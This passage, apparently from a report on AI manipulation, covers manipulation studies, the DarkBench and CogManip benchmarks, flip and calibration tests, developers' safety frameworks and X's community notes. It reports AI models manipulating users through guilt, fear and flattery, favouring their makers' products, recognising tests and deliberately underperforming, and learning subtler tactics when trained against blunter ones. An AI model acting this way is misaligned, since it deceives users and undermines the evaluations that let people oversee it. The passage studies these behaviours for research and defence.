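The reply is weaker for chatbots because their design features often consist of sentences. In May 2025, in a case over the death of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties later settled, so the question remains open. Even if the company that runs a chatbot has no strong free-speech right in its output, users may have a right to receive it.

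Where they have a choice, legislators can reduce the risk by regulating a product's functions instead of its messages. A court enforcing a ban on guilt trips has to interpret what the AI companion wrote, but it would not have to do this under a rule that the conversation ends when the user says goodbye.

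## Testing AI systems for manipulation

Courts and regulators usually act after people have been using a product for years. A developer can test a model before release, but must first decide whether to measure how the model tries to influence people, how those attempts affect them, or both. The Google DeepMind study with the one-sided adviser measured both.

### Measuring attempts and results

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with people in the UK, the US and India. To measure process harm, they counted how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics. As a stand-in for outcome harm, they measured how much people's beliefs and choices changed.

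About a third of participants talked to the one-sided adviser, which had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone. Another third read slanted cards. The rest talked to a model instructed to pursue its hidden goal using specific manipulative tactics.

Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. They then faced choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or give part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could invest bonus money in the strategy they had just chosen, and in the health studies, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

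The researchers looked for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt the information around them, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A second language model checked every reply in the policy conversations for these tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model that was given only a goal and not told to manipulate.

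The table covers people who started out opposed to whatever the cards or the model were promoting. It gives the share who had switched sides by the end.

| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy studies, the model told to manipulate used tactics more than three times as often as the other model, but did not do detectably better on any of the four outcomes. Across all three subjects, the two models differed detectably in only three of the 12 comparisons, one in finance and two in health.

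The model did worst on health, where it beat the cards at changing people's minds only when told to manipulate. Participants also found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about medical subjects. But the weak result may partly be due to the health cards, which were unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users.

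Results for India differed from those for the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more willing to sign or pay in the policy and health studies, but fewer of them became more convinced of their original view. These figures combine people who talked to the model with people who read cards, so they may show how people in each country respond to such studies rather than how easily AI influences them. Even so, a developer couldn't safely assume that a test on British users would predict results in India.

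### What a count of tactics leaves out

People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The researchers did not adjust these correlations for the number of comparisons, and had to revise them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. Causation could also run the other way, because a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. Determining the direction would require randomly assigning the tactics.

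Counting only manipulative phrases would have made the model told to manipulate look more than three times worse, although people's opinions on policy ended up about the same. The count is still useful because a guilt trip is manipulative even when it fails, but it can't replace measuring how people are affected.

Measuring outcomes isn't enough either. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it doesn't separate manipulation from other persuasion. No participants talked to a model without a goal, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from the model's slant and how much from the conversation itself. Some people may have invested more boldly because the chat helped them understand the funds. Adding a group that talked to a balanced model would help separate the effect of the slant from that of the conversation.

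The AI judge is another source of error. It classified 94.8% of clear examples correctly, but only 57.3% of a harder set. When experts labelled a few of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with ordinary people was slightly below 0, so replacing the judge with human reviewers would not solve the problem. Part of the difficulty lies in the definitions. An appeal to fear counts as manipulative only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so a judge has to know how great the danger really is.

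Averaging over thousands of replies cancels out random mistakes, but not a consistent bias. If the judge labels every mention of a health risk as fearmongering, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise but still wrong.

The study is also limited because it tested one model, in text, on paid volunteers who had nothing serious to lose, and it left out companionship and mental health. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and says Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and AI agents. The company is also considering how to test deeply held personal beliefs ethically. Because researchers can't deliberately cause serious harm, such as ruining someone's finances, studies like this one will always have to infer it from small changes.

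### Benchmarks without human subjects

Recruiting 10,000 people to test every new model would be slow and expensive. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or scenarios, are much cheaper and put nobody at risk.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of bad behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products, posing as a friend to keep the user talking, and changing the meaning of a text while summarising it. Across 14 models, all now old, such behaviour appeared in 48% of conversations on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

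DarkBench uses prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, so its 48% figure doesn't show how often that behaviour occurs in ordinary use. One of its six categories, willingness to produce harmful content, isn't manipulation of the user. Category names can also mislead. DarkBench found sycophancy in only 13% of conversations, whereas Cheng and colleagues, who used accounts of real disputes, found that when people were in the wrong, models endorsed them about half the time. The two tests used different models, but they also looked for different things under the same name.

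Three AI models did the marking, and Gemini was more lenient than the other two when Gemini models favoured Google's products. Using markers from different companies makes this kind of bias easier to spot.

DarkBench evaluates a single reply, but manipulation can build up over a conversation. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a pension product or confiding in an assistant. In each one, the tested model received a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses, then talked for four rounds with GPT-4o, which played the user. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each of 15 manipulative tactics from 0 to 10, using the tested model's replies and private reasoning.

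Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150 for manipulation. GPT-5.4 was about as capable but scored lower, which suggests that more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative. However, the scoring was strict. The judge was told not to give zeros lightly, and that even one extra sentence of sympathy could be manipulative if the model had planned it. The judge's totals correlated at only 0.459 with those of human annotators, after adjusting for how generously each annotator scored.

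In the benchmark's most striking result, simulated users resisted less in more manipulative conversations, with a correlation of −0.89. This is also its least reliable result, because Yue and colleagues had told the simulated user to waver 30–60% of the time when the AI targeted a weakness, and the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance. These choices made a strong correlation likely however real people would have behaved.

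In CogManip, where a model plays the user, emotional blackmail had the strongest link with the user giving in. Among the real people in Google DeepMind's study, however, appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change of belief. Real people can get annoyed, become suspicious or close the app, as some users of companion apps do when a chatbot begs them to stay. A simulated user does these things only if the model playing it has learned to, and CogManip's user never left early.

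Simulated users may also change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced participants with a language model, manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 22.3% of replies from the model given only a goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. The researchers think this is because simulated participants converse differently, but they could also prompt the model more aggressively with no real people at risk, which may have contributed. Benchmarks are therefore best for quick comparisons between versions of a model, while estimating how much a model influences people requires real participants.

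### Swap tests

Testers can run several useful tests without deciding what counts as manipulation. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a public set of tests for trustworthy AI, including "flip tests". In a flip test, a tester asks the same question twice, changing only the name of a company, party or client, and checks whether the answer changes.

Suppose a company called Alder makes an assistant, and its main rival is Birch. A tester asks the assistant to rate the clarity of 100 product descriptions out of 10, once with Alder's name on each and once with Birch's. Only the name changes, so the tester doesn't need to know how clear the descriptions really are. The average rating is 7.4 for Alder and 6.6 for Birch, so the assistant favours its maker by 0.8 points. If the gap varies between descriptions with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the average gap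 is 2/√100, or 0.2. The measured gap is four times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The same method can detect flattery. A tester could describe a quarrel between two sisters twice, once as the elder and once as the younger, without changing the facts. If the assistant tells each sister that the other was to blame, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. This makes sycophancy much easier to penalise in training.

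Swap tests have two main weaknesses. A name can be relevant evidence, since a company that has lied about its products deserves more doubt than one that hasn't, so testers should choose questions where a company's record doesn't matter, such as how clearly it writes. Swap tests also can't detect bad treatment that everyone receives, so a companion app that begs all its users to stay would pass.

### Calibration

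An assistant is calibrated if things it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Forethought suggests scoring this with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to someone who states their honest probability. A common one is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

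Suppose ten founders ask an assistant whether their businesses will survive the first year. It tells each of them 80%, and eight survive. Its score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16. An assistant that told everyone 100% would score 0.20, and one that always said 50% would score 0.25.

Exaggerating worsens the assistant's expected score under this rule. If an event's true probability is q and the assistant says p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The assistant can change only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. If the assistant had said 80% out of kindness and only five of the ten businesses had survived, it would have scored 0.34, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% to everyone.

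A calibration test could therefore have caught the assistant that overpraised a weak business plan, if the assistant had stated its confidence as a number and somebody had later checked how the plan turned out. Most advice comes with no such number and no later check, and people rarely learn whether they should have taken a different job or ended a relationship. A calibrated assistant can still mislead by choosing which facts to mention, because its score covers only the questions it answers.

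### Pedantic mode

Forethought's "pedantic mode" is meant to catch true statements that mislead. A tool would list every claim a careful reader could reasonably take from an AI assistant's answer, then check each one against sources. The assistant would lose points for anything that could be read as false, even if it was literally true.

Suppose an assistant says, "No study has found that this supplement damages the liver." If nobody has looked, the sentence is literally true, but many readers will conclude that the supplement is safe. A pedantic assistant would say, "Nobody has studied whether this supplement damages the liver." Pedantic mode should rule out the first sentence, though an instruction to use only accurate arguments, like the one in the conspiracy experiments, might allow it.

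The main difficulty is deciding what a careful reader could reasonably infer. Almost any sentence can mislead somebody, and an assistant that guarded against every misreading would be exhausting to use. Forethought's proposal includes a separate penalty for hedging that hides what the assistant is committed to, which would stop it from avoiding errors by being vague. The word "mode" also suggests that people would switch it on when they wanted every ambiguity removed, as they might when comparing cancer treatments but probably wouldn't when choosing a film.

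Forethought expects few people to look up the results of such tests. It hopes that journalists will use the results and that developers will train their models to do well on the tests. Ordinary users would then benefit from the tests without reading about them, as car buyers do from crash tests.

### What developers have committed to

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Version 3.1 of the framework (Google, 2026) sets a threshold at which a model could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", by enough to make severe, large-scale harm more likely. If a model reached the threshold, Google would release it only after an internal body had reviewed a written safety case and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

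Google labels the threshold exploratory and gives no numbers, so it is unclear whether a model that shifts opinions by 13 percentage points, as models did in the debating experiments, would reach it. When judging whether the risk is acceptable, Google can also consider whether competitors already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. This makes sense for a single company, since holding back its own model would then prevent little harm, but standards could fall across the industry if every company did the same.

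Google also treats manipulation as misuse, where somebody uses the model to cause harm. The threshold therefore doesn't cover a product that its maker has tuned to keep people talking, or one that flatters users by accident. The framework recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches the threshold, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

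In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The first version had tracked it as one of four main risks, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other measures, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of influence operations. These measures may suit everyday manipulation better than a threshold for catastrophic harm, but the change also ended the framework's requirement to measure persuasion before each major release.

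OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in its Model Spec, which it revises often. Under the December 2025 version, models were not to flatter, or to pursue an agenda of their own by manipulating users, hiding relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively. They could write political arguments for a broad audience, but not material that exploited the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them.

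Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets Claude change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but prohibits techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It also gives a rule of thumb: if Claude is influencing people in ways it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build on Claude can't switch off the ban on manipulating users against their own interests. The constitution would permit the frightening anti-smoking advert but not a companion app's guilt trip. It combines parts of the trickery and hidden-influence accounts of manipulation.

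Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery when the company released a model update that flattered users in April 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues gave it permission to invent evidence. Still, published rules give outside testers something definite to check. If a company's rules forbid emphasising facts selectively, testers can check whether its model does so and hold the company to its rules.

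### Training to the test

Kran and colleagues suggest that developers use DarkBench to train the bad behaviour out of their models. This would probably improve the scores, but the models may learn to avoid the behaviour DarkBench tests for and keep similar behaviour that it doesn't cover.

CogManip's results hint at how this might happen. In 13,000 conversations, models never used two of the bluntest tactics: flatly denying facts the user had stated, and defending an error after the user had pointed it out. They often used vaguer ones, such as redefining a risk to make it sound smaller. Yue and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training heavily penalises the blunt tactics, leaving models with the subtle ones.

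Yue and colleagues also instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. Its average score fell by 1.03 points for emotional blackmail and by 1.41 for encouraging dependence, but rose for evasive wording and for hiding an intention to steer the user. They think the higher scores may reflect harmless caution, which is plausible given how strictly the judge scored. Even so, a test that covered only blackmail and dependence would have missed these increases.

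Forethought recommends changing the tests from time to time so that developers can't train models to pass a fixed set. Independent testers could also keep some scenarios secret. Studies with people are harder to game because they measure how participants were affected, whatever tactics the model used.

### Models that recognise tests

Since at least 2025, developers have reported that their models sometimes remark that they seem to be in a test. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with real users, or hide how persuasive it can be. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

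Manipulation tests are often easy for models to recognise. CogManip's instructions to the tested model include one heading for the model's hidden performance target and another for the user's weaknesses, which few real companies would write so plainly. The benchmark therefore can't show whether GPT-5.4 scored low because it is reluctant to manipulate people or because it recognised the test.

One remedy is to test finished products by using them like an ordinary customer, as De Freitas and colleagues did when they said goodbye to companion apps. The chatbot then runs with the company's real instructions, which Kran and colleagues could not examine, and a goodbye gives little sign of a test. Developers can also check samples of real conversations, with suitable privacy protection, for the behaviour they measured before release. If a model flatters customers much more often than it flattered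 testers, the developer should stop relying on the test.

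## Community notes

A company can retrain a model that fails a manipulation test, but misleading claims also come from people and from untested AI systems. Community notes respond to such claims after they appear in public. On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Ranking content by this kind of approval, instead of by total approval, is called bridging.

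### From proposal to display

The system began in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch. It now works as follows:

1. A contributor writes a note, typically one or two sentences with links to sources.
2. Other contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0.
3. An algorithm recalculates every note's score about once an hour.
4. If a note meets the requirements, X holds it back for 30 to 60 minutes and then shows it to everyone who sees the post.
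5. Later ratings can still remove the note, until X fixes its status two weeks after someone wrote it.

X tells users that its staff can't edit notes and that it takes no action against a post merely for having a note. The company also publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can check how the system works.

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 1.85 million notes in X's data up to January 2025. Only 7.9% had the status "helpful" and 4.0% "not helpful"; the remaining 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. Yet about 60% of individual ratings were "helpful". Notes mostly fail because they get too few ratings or because only one side approves of them.

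### How the algorithm finds agreement

The algorithm tries to predict each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The algorithm finds the values that best predict the ratings, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. Two people who regularly give opposite ratings to the same notes get viewpoints of opposite signs. A note's helpfulness is the approval that remains after the algorithm accounts for the rater's generosity and for the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's.

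According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main algorithm publishes a note only if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also pass several other checks, such as having sufficiently more "helpful" than "not helpful" ratings. X has added further scoring models, including one from late 2025 that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

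Suppose that the overall mean is 0.3, all raters have a leniency of 0, and they belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Everyone in the first camp gives note A a 1, and everyone in the second gives it a 0. To predict these ratings exactly, the algorithm needs:

- 0.3 + helpfulness + viewpoint = 1
- 0.3 + helpfulness − viewpoint = 0

Adding the two lines gives 0.6 + 2 × helpfulness = 1, so note A's helpfulness is 0.2 and X doesn't show it. Its helpfulness would still be 0.2 if 90% of the raters belonged to the approving camp, although a simple vote would then pass the note by nine to one. Both camps give note B an average rating of 0.8, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5, and X shows it.

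The real system also shrinks its estimates towards zero, to avoid publishing a note because of a few lucky ratings. Laprevotte calculates that this has about the same effect as adding nine imaginary ratings that show no helpfulness. With ten real ratings, note B's score would be 0.5 × 10/19, or 0.26, and it would need 36 real ratings to reach 0.40.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports an overall mean of about 0.17 in X's data, lower than in this example. A note that every rater in both camps rates 1 can therefore score up to 0.83 before shrinkage, and needs about nine ratings. This is close to the effective minimum of ten that Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report from inside the company in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

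Shrinkage also affects notes that only one camp has rated. If only the first camp has rated note A, its approval could mean that the note is helpful or that it suits that camp. The algorithm penalises its estimate of helpfulness five times as heavily as its estimate of viewpoint, so it attributes five-sixths of the approval to viewpoint. Even with very many ratings, note A's helpfulness would be only about 0.12. Another "helpful" rating from the same camp can even lower the note's score, because it makes the note look more partisan.

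### Effects on sharing, deletion and later posts

Notes reduce the spread of the posts they appear on. In randomised tests, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). The company ran these tests itself during the pilot, so the results may not hold for X now.

Later research followed real posts on X. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues, which estimated how far each post would have spread without its note by comparing it with similar posts. The study found that reposts fell by 46% once the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues estimated that a note reduced a post's spread by 62% and raised the odds of its author deleting it by 103%. For example, a 5% chance of deletion would become just under 10%. Neither study randomly assigned the notes, so posts with notes may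 have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

These reductions apply only after a note appears, and Laprevotte cites evidence that about 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened by then. If the same holds for reposts, a note that cuts the remaining reposts by 46% prevents only about 9% of the total. Laprevotte also mentions a study of the programme's gradual introduction that found only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation. In July 2026, Elon Musk said that X would send users direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). These messages could reach people who saw a post before its note appeared.

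Users don't seem to learn much from notes on their posts. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) examined 11.9 million posts from 19,854 accounts. After a correction, the accounts did not post less overall or produce detectably less misleading content, and those that had posted the most misleading content beforehand posted more of it afterwards. Users may be deleting corrected posts to limit embarrassment without changing their habits.

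Community notes about COVID-19 vaccines are usually accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals checked such notes and found 97% entirely accurate. But contributors writing about vaccines can link to a large body of published research, and notes about a disputed video from a war zone could easily be less accurate.

### Delay and missing notes

A note appears about 26 hours after the post on average, according to Laprevotte. Professional fact-checkers were slower during the 2022 American midterms, publishing a median of four days after a false story first appeared. Ordinary replies are much faster. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of the misleading ones had drawn a debunking reply within two hours. But readers have to find such a reply among all the others, and no one has checked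 whether both camps accept it.

The share of misleading posts that ever get a note is harder to measure, because somebody would first have to count the misleading posts. The closest figure, which Laprevotte takes from an earlier study, is that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show one. Some of those posts presumably weren't misleading, so the figure isn't a failure rate. Notes can still be missing when people need them most. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* describes research by the think tank Demos, which found that during the riots in Britain in summer 2024, notes were largely invisible to users and failed to contain the false claims that fuelled the violence.

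Many good notes get too few ratings. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that had passed every check in the main algorithm except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 69% received no ratings from established contributors after the first three days.

Laprevotte therefore proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes that X has already published. The comparison uses eight measures, including how much support and opposition the note has from each side. Of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, X published 91,670, and this rule would have added another 35,945.

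The extra notes would have been slightly worse than the ones X published. X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate a note, which avoids relying on people already interested in the subject. About 86% of these users' ratings of the extra notes were favourable, compared with 91% for the published notes. The rule would also have saved little time, publishing a typical note less than an hour earlier than X did.

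### Partisan and coordinated rating

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites research showing that contributors tend to write critical notes on posts by political opponents and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. The algorithm is designed to discount this partisan bias, but it is less effective against coordinated ratings.

Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel owner who asked his more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of his false posts about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had reached "helpful" status about three hours after its author proposed it, and lost that status within about a day of the appeal. The reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another. They couldn't see who had rated the note, so the appeal may not have been the cause, but a note close to the threshold doesn't need many hostile ratings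 to lose its "helpful" status.

In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes of their choice. Selvam and colleagues showed that a small coordinated group could also make some poor notes appear to have support from both camps, and X has since added countermeasures. X's full system also looks for groups of accounts that rate together, which the main formula doesn't do.

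Protecting notes against suppression can make false ones easier to promote. Under Laprevotte's rule, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts could promote 17.7% of their targets, up from 4.0%. A platform has to decide which risk it considers worse. Hiding a good note leaves readers no better informed than before, while publishing a bad one gives a false claim the apparent backing of both sides.

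### AI-written notes on X

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, but people still do all the rating. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) studied the first seven months, in which AI systems wrote 7.4% of notes. X published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that received enough ratings for a verdict, the verdict was favourable for 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. Raters praised the AI notes for being direct, neutral and well sourced. Their most common criticism was that the notes were unnecessary.

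AI writers can choose easier posts, so these figures don't prove that they write better notes. However, Miller and colleagues mention a field study in which Li and Bakker accounted for how many ratings each note received and also found that AI notes did better than the human average.

AI note-writing has since grown quickly. In June 2026, the Community Writer, an AI system built and run by the company that owns X, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, according to Miller and colleagues. It proposed the first note on 60% of the posts that both it and other writers covered. By September, X was publishing 86% more notes a day than a year earlier. Human writers still matter, as 30% of the posts with a published note had only human-written proposals, compared with 42% that had only AI-written ones.

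The main limit is now raters' time, and the Community Writer uses it sparingly. One model picks posts that are likely to end up with a published note. Two others research the subject and draft notes, and several more reject weak drafts. After submission, another model monitors the ratings and can delete a failing note after as few as three ratings. The system produced more than half of the published notes with only 22% of all ratings. X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day, based on its recent success rate. A writer with a 10% success rate may propose 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% rate may propose 500.

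All of this rewards approval, and chatbots learned to flatter by being rewarded for approval. Approval from both camps is a much better target than approval from one user, because a note that flatters one side will lose the other side's approval. But it still rewards AI writers for avoiding subjects on which the camps disagree. In the largest stream of candidate posts, the model that picks promising posts discarded about a quarter of those that later received a successful note from human contributors. Some of these posts probably had few readers, which would make it hard for any note to get enough ratings, so the loss isn't all due to controversy.

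X's own role has also grown. DiResta (2026), a researcher who studies election rumours, points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. Users still decide which notes appear, as originally intended, but they increasingly choose among drafts from X's software. X has published that software's code and gives it no special access, which makes a hidden slant easier to find. Even so, a platform could protect a favoured politician by having its AI writers skip his posts, which would leave users with fewer notes to approve.

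### Meta and TikTok

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its American fact-checking programme, which had paid professional organisations, with community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It based its system on X's published algorithm. Laprevotte reports that Meta publishes only 6% of proposed notes. The notes cover only unpaid public posts, as Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) explains, so they can't correct a misleading advert.

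The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote since the change. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that the notes corrected politicians, but that amateurs behaved differently from professional fact-checkers. A note can add useful background without addressing whether a claim is true, so the number of published notes overstates the number of false claims corrected.

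Before expanding Community Notes abroad, Meta asked the Oversight Board, a body it created to review its content decisions, for advice. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) doubted that notes could do much about harmful misinformation, given the delays and the small number published. It advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or with a history of large disinformation networks. It also advised against introducing them in repressive countries until Meta could show that it would protect contributors' identities, since a government might punish people for correcting it.

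In June, Meta said it would follow the Board's first recommendation in part and keep the Board informed about the criteria for expansion. In September, it began testing notes in 16 countries, including Mexico, Argentina, El Salvador and Venezuela (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America*). If Meta publishes the results, these tests should provide some of the evidence the Board lacked.

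TikTok's version is called Footnotes. In September 2026, Miller and colleagues still listed TikTok among the platforms using such notes. But Selvam and colleagues knew of only two companies, X and Meta, that had disclosed what kind of bridging algorithm they use to check facts, so researchers can't examine TikTok's notes as they have examined X's.

### Agreement and truth

Community notes are attractive as a defence mainly because they need no official judge of truth. A government or company that labels claims false has to be right, and people who distrust it will ignore even its correct labels. A note supported by people from opposing camps is harder to dismiss as propaganda. Readers also trust notes more than simple warning labels, largely because notes explain why a post is misleading.

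Bridging filters out errors that appeal to only one side, but it leaves in errors that both sides share. For example, controlled trials have failed to support the idea that sugar makes children hyperactive. If most people on both sides believed it anyway, they might give poor ratings to a note correcting it, while a note repeating it could pass easily.

It also filters out truths that one side rejects. In the worked example, note A would score 0.2 whether it was party propaganda or an accurate correction that half the raters didn't want to hear. DiResta writes that the belief that elections are rigged has become "MAGA catechism", so accurate notes about vote counting may fail because so many people hold the false belief. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue told the Oversight Board that notes tend to appear on low-stakes content, while polarising claims often go unanswered. This problem would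 remain even with perfect raters and no delay, because the algorithm is designed to withhold a note when the camps disagree about it.

The absence of a note can also mislead people who often see notes on X. They may assume that a post without one has passed a check, when a proposed note may not yet have the ten ratings it needs.

The algorithm also accounts for only one division in society. This works well enough in the United States, where opinions on many subjects follow party lines. The Oversight Board warns that in other countries religion, language, caste and ethnicity may divide people in ways that a single scale can't describe. In a country where left and right argue about taxes but share a dislike of the same minority, a misleading note about that minority could win support from both, and the algorithm would count this as agreement between opponents. The algorithm could use more than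 one scale, but it would then need more ratings to place each person, and ratings are already scarce.

### Private conversations

Community notes work best against a specific public claim that many people will see. They can help with the one-sided adviser from the test cases if it posts publicly, because a contributor can add the fact it left out without accusing it of manipulation. They do little against the soft-drink advert, the endless feed or the companion that begs its user to stay, because none of these depends on a claim that a note could correct.

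Community notes can't cover private conversations with AI, because contributors can't write notes on replies that only one person has seen, and most users wouldn't want strangers reading their chats. Notes would also be too slow. The AI systems in the debating experiments made dozens of claims per conversation, whereas a single note needs at least ten ratings and usually takes hours. An assistant could look up existing notes when a conversation turned to a claim that contributors had already addressed, but this would depend on whether the company running the assistant wanted such claims corrected.

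### Notes across the web

Much misleading public content appears on sites that don't have community notes. Forethought proposes extending the notes to the whole internet. Someone reading a news article in an ordinary browser would see a card beside a questionable claim, with context and links to the evidence. AI systems would write the cards. Another AI system would predict which cards a large consensus of readers would find helpful, so that a card could appear before many people had rated it. Readers' ratings would then show whether the predictions were right.

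Forethought estimates that covering one post would cost between $0.01 and $0.10. This assumes that a high-quality model produces about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) to decide whether a note is needed, research it and write it. Forethought calls the figure very rough, and thinks 100 tokens is probably too few and 10,000 probably too many. Images and video would cost more.

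The estimate seems low for posts that need serious research, since the Community Writer can produce six drafts for one post and run ten or more checks on them. If there were 16 steps and each used 1,000 tokens, the cost would be $0.16 to $1.60. For an article with 10,000 readers, that is still at most 0.016 cents per reader, and with a cheap first filter, most pages wouldn't need the full process. The full process would rarely be worth the cost for a page with three readers.

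Forethought expects the harder problems to be social, such as whether people will adopt the tool and trust good versions of it more than distorted ones. People who install a browser extension to check what they read are probably not the ones who most need it. Publishers may also object to strangers' comments on their pages, and a political group could offer a rival tool whose notes favour its side.

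Relying on predicted ratings would also give a model some of the raters' power to decide which notes appear. On X, a note appears only after people with differing views have read and approved it. Under Forethought's proposal, a model trained on past ratings could publish a note first, and a page with few visitors might never get the real ratings needed to correct it. The model would be least reliable on new subjects, where past ratings are a poor guide to what people would accept. Forethought suggests starting with better note-writing bots for X and partnerships with other platforms, where there are already enough raters to catch the model's mistakes.

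## Prediction markets and track records

Prediction markets reward people for being right, whereas community notes reward them for writing what both sides accept, which isn't always true. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so they can lose money by believing a misleading forecast. The two largest markets are Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US federal government, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. Their combined monthly trading rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026).

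### From prices to probabilities

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins costs 60 cents. Someone who gives her a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying one, and someone who gives her a 50% chance expects to gain by selling. Purchases raise the price and sales lower it until the two balance, so people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. That reading is approximate, because a trader with $1 million can move the price further than a trader with $50 who is equally well informed.

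Now suppose a supporter buys enough contracts to push the price to 80 cents, just to make the candidate look like a winner. A bet against the candidate then costs 20 cents, but is worth 40 cents if her real chance of winning is still 60%. Other traders can profit by making that bet, which pushes the price back down, and the supporter's expected losses pay for their expected profits.

In a small market, there may be nobody to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson designed a solution, which Hanson (2003) describes in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*. An automated market maker always offers to trade, and sets its prices with a market scoring rule. In the most common version, it keeps track of this quantity:

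cost = b × ln(sum of exp(q/b))

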